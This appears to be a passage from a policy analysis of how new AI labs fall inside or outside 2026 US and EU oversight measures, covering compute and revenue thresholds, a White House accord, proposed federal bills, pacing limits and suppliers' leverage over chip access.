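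An order signed in June 2026 brought back a government review of models before release. The review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land. The review is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the participants. Thirty days is useful for testing a finished model, but the review gives no warning before the model exists, and a new lab must first agree to take part.

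### Thresholds that exempt a new lab

The training estimates for recent newcomers show how much depends on where lawmakers set the limit:

| Model | Estimated training operations | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California's and the 2023 US threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10²⁴ in pretraining, up to 2.8 × 10²⁵ in total | Uncertain | Below |
| Inkling | About 1.1 × 10²⁵ in pretraining | Just above | Below |
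| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

The DeepSeek-V3 figure uses the same approximation as the Inkling figure, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The model that made DeepSeek competitive would not have triggered the EU's presumption or the American reporting duty. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 could be matched with about 4 × 10²³ in 2026.

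Revenue thresholds exempt new labs more directly. SB 53's main duty, publishing a safety framework, applies only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The revenue of affiliated companies counts, so a new lab with a rich parent can be covered, but an independent start-up that has not yet released a product is exempt.

Several federal proposals would treat newcomers very differently:

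| Proposal | Who would be covered | A lab before its first product |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned the operator at least $500 million the year before | Exempt |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered if it spends enough |
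| National AI Charter Act | AI companies of every size | Covered |

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a system. The rules would be due 90 days after enactment, which is quick, but the Act covers only systems offered to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). SSI has no product, so it would be exempt however capable its internal models became.

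*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a spending test of $1 billion a year, which could cover some labs before they have any revenue. Reflection could qualify because its contracts are worth more than $7 billion until 2029, or over $2 billion a year if it pays evenly. But the test would have missed Anthropic itself when it was training the first Claude in 2022. Anthropic had announced only about $700 million in investment by then, so it could hardly have been spending $1 billion a year.

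The investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, by contrast objects that the draft bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His concern is reasonable for expensive duties such as audits. A short notification costs far less, so lawmakers could require it at a low threshold and reserve audits for larger developers. The charter proposal goes much further, requiring even small companies to get approval to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal does not define an AI company.

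### How soon a non-signatory could matter

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. Each is to set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board oversight committee. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

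Some labs that didn't sign the accord mattered from the day it was signed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was just over four months behind the frontier when it came out in July. Thinking Machines had already passed the loose test, and Reflection released Beam 17 days after the signing, well before the accord's first deadline.

A lab that gave its first signal on the day of the signing would take longer:

| Path | First competitive model |
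|---|---|
| New lab using open weights, 4.5 months | Mid-February 2027 |
| Fast lab, 8 months | Late May 2027 |
| Median of the successful older labs, 20 months | Late May 2028 |

Each of these dates falls after the accord's deadlines, so its signatories would have time to invite the newcomer. A law might not take effect in time. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 3 January 2027, the first day of its new term, most of the act's measures would begin in July 2028, after all three models had come out.

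The accord asks for safety controls and does not limit how fast its signatories advance. The SAFE AI Act would. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI set limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or on the resources it puts into developing them. Newcomers matter more under such a limit, because those it does not cover can catch up. The time they need is

t = m × r ÷ (n − p)

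where m is how many months behind the newcomer is, r is the frontier's pace before the limit, n is the newcomer's pace and p is the leaders' pace under the limit. If the newcomer keeps improving at the frontier's old pace and the leaders slow to half of it, t is twice m. Kimi K3's developer would draw level in about eight months, and a lab eight months behind, as Thinking Machines may have been in November, in 16. If the leaders stopped completely, these times would halve.

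Newcomers' speed is the best argument that they could undo a pacing agreement, but they would probably be slower under one. They learn from the leaders' models and methods, and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. A binding ban could also discourage newcomers from starting. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, partly because investors would withdraw, though he calls the figure speculative. A voluntary pact would not have that effect, and investors might even put more money into labs outside it.

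### Whether suppliers could hold newcomers to terms

The opposing view is that newcomers depend on a few suppliers, who could refuse to serve a lab that rejects the agreed controls. SSI is relying on Nvidia for its next computing systems, and Reflection is relying on SpaceX and Nebius for access to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia signed the accord, and SpaceX, also a signatory, is among the companies now carrying it out. Nvidia and SpaceX could therefore pressure two of the best-known new labs without any new law. The accord's four layers of controls don't require them to do so, since these apply to each company's own models.

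Some suppliers, including SpaceX and Google, compete with the labs that rent their computing power, and could use safety conditions to hold back a rival. Jayapal's proposal would bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, partly to stop suppliers from controlling the models that depend on them. A public authority that set the same terms for every customer would reduce this risk, but it would need longer to act than a single supplier.

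Governments can reach some foreign suppliers too. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on overseas data centres that rent restricted chips to Chinese developers, as Lau and colleagues report. The United States and nine partners had just promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The partners do not include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, or China, which has its own chipmakers and several of the labs closest to the frontier. In September, Washington and Beijing had discussed a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was still not working in mid-November.

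Suppliers have the most power over a lab that needs thousands of chips for a long time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months, and outlines six ways to check it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon, while devices that monitor the chips need more research. Even a complete system would miss smaller projects. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months, close to the lower limit of that definition. Beam's final training may have taken little more than one month on its 10,500 chips. Scher reports that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s each, a scale that no known method could reliably detect.

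Testing those ideas at scale takes far more computing power, so suppliers could still delay a newcomer that trains its own large model. They could do much less to delay a company that only post-trains open weights, because it can rent a smaller cluster for a few weeks.
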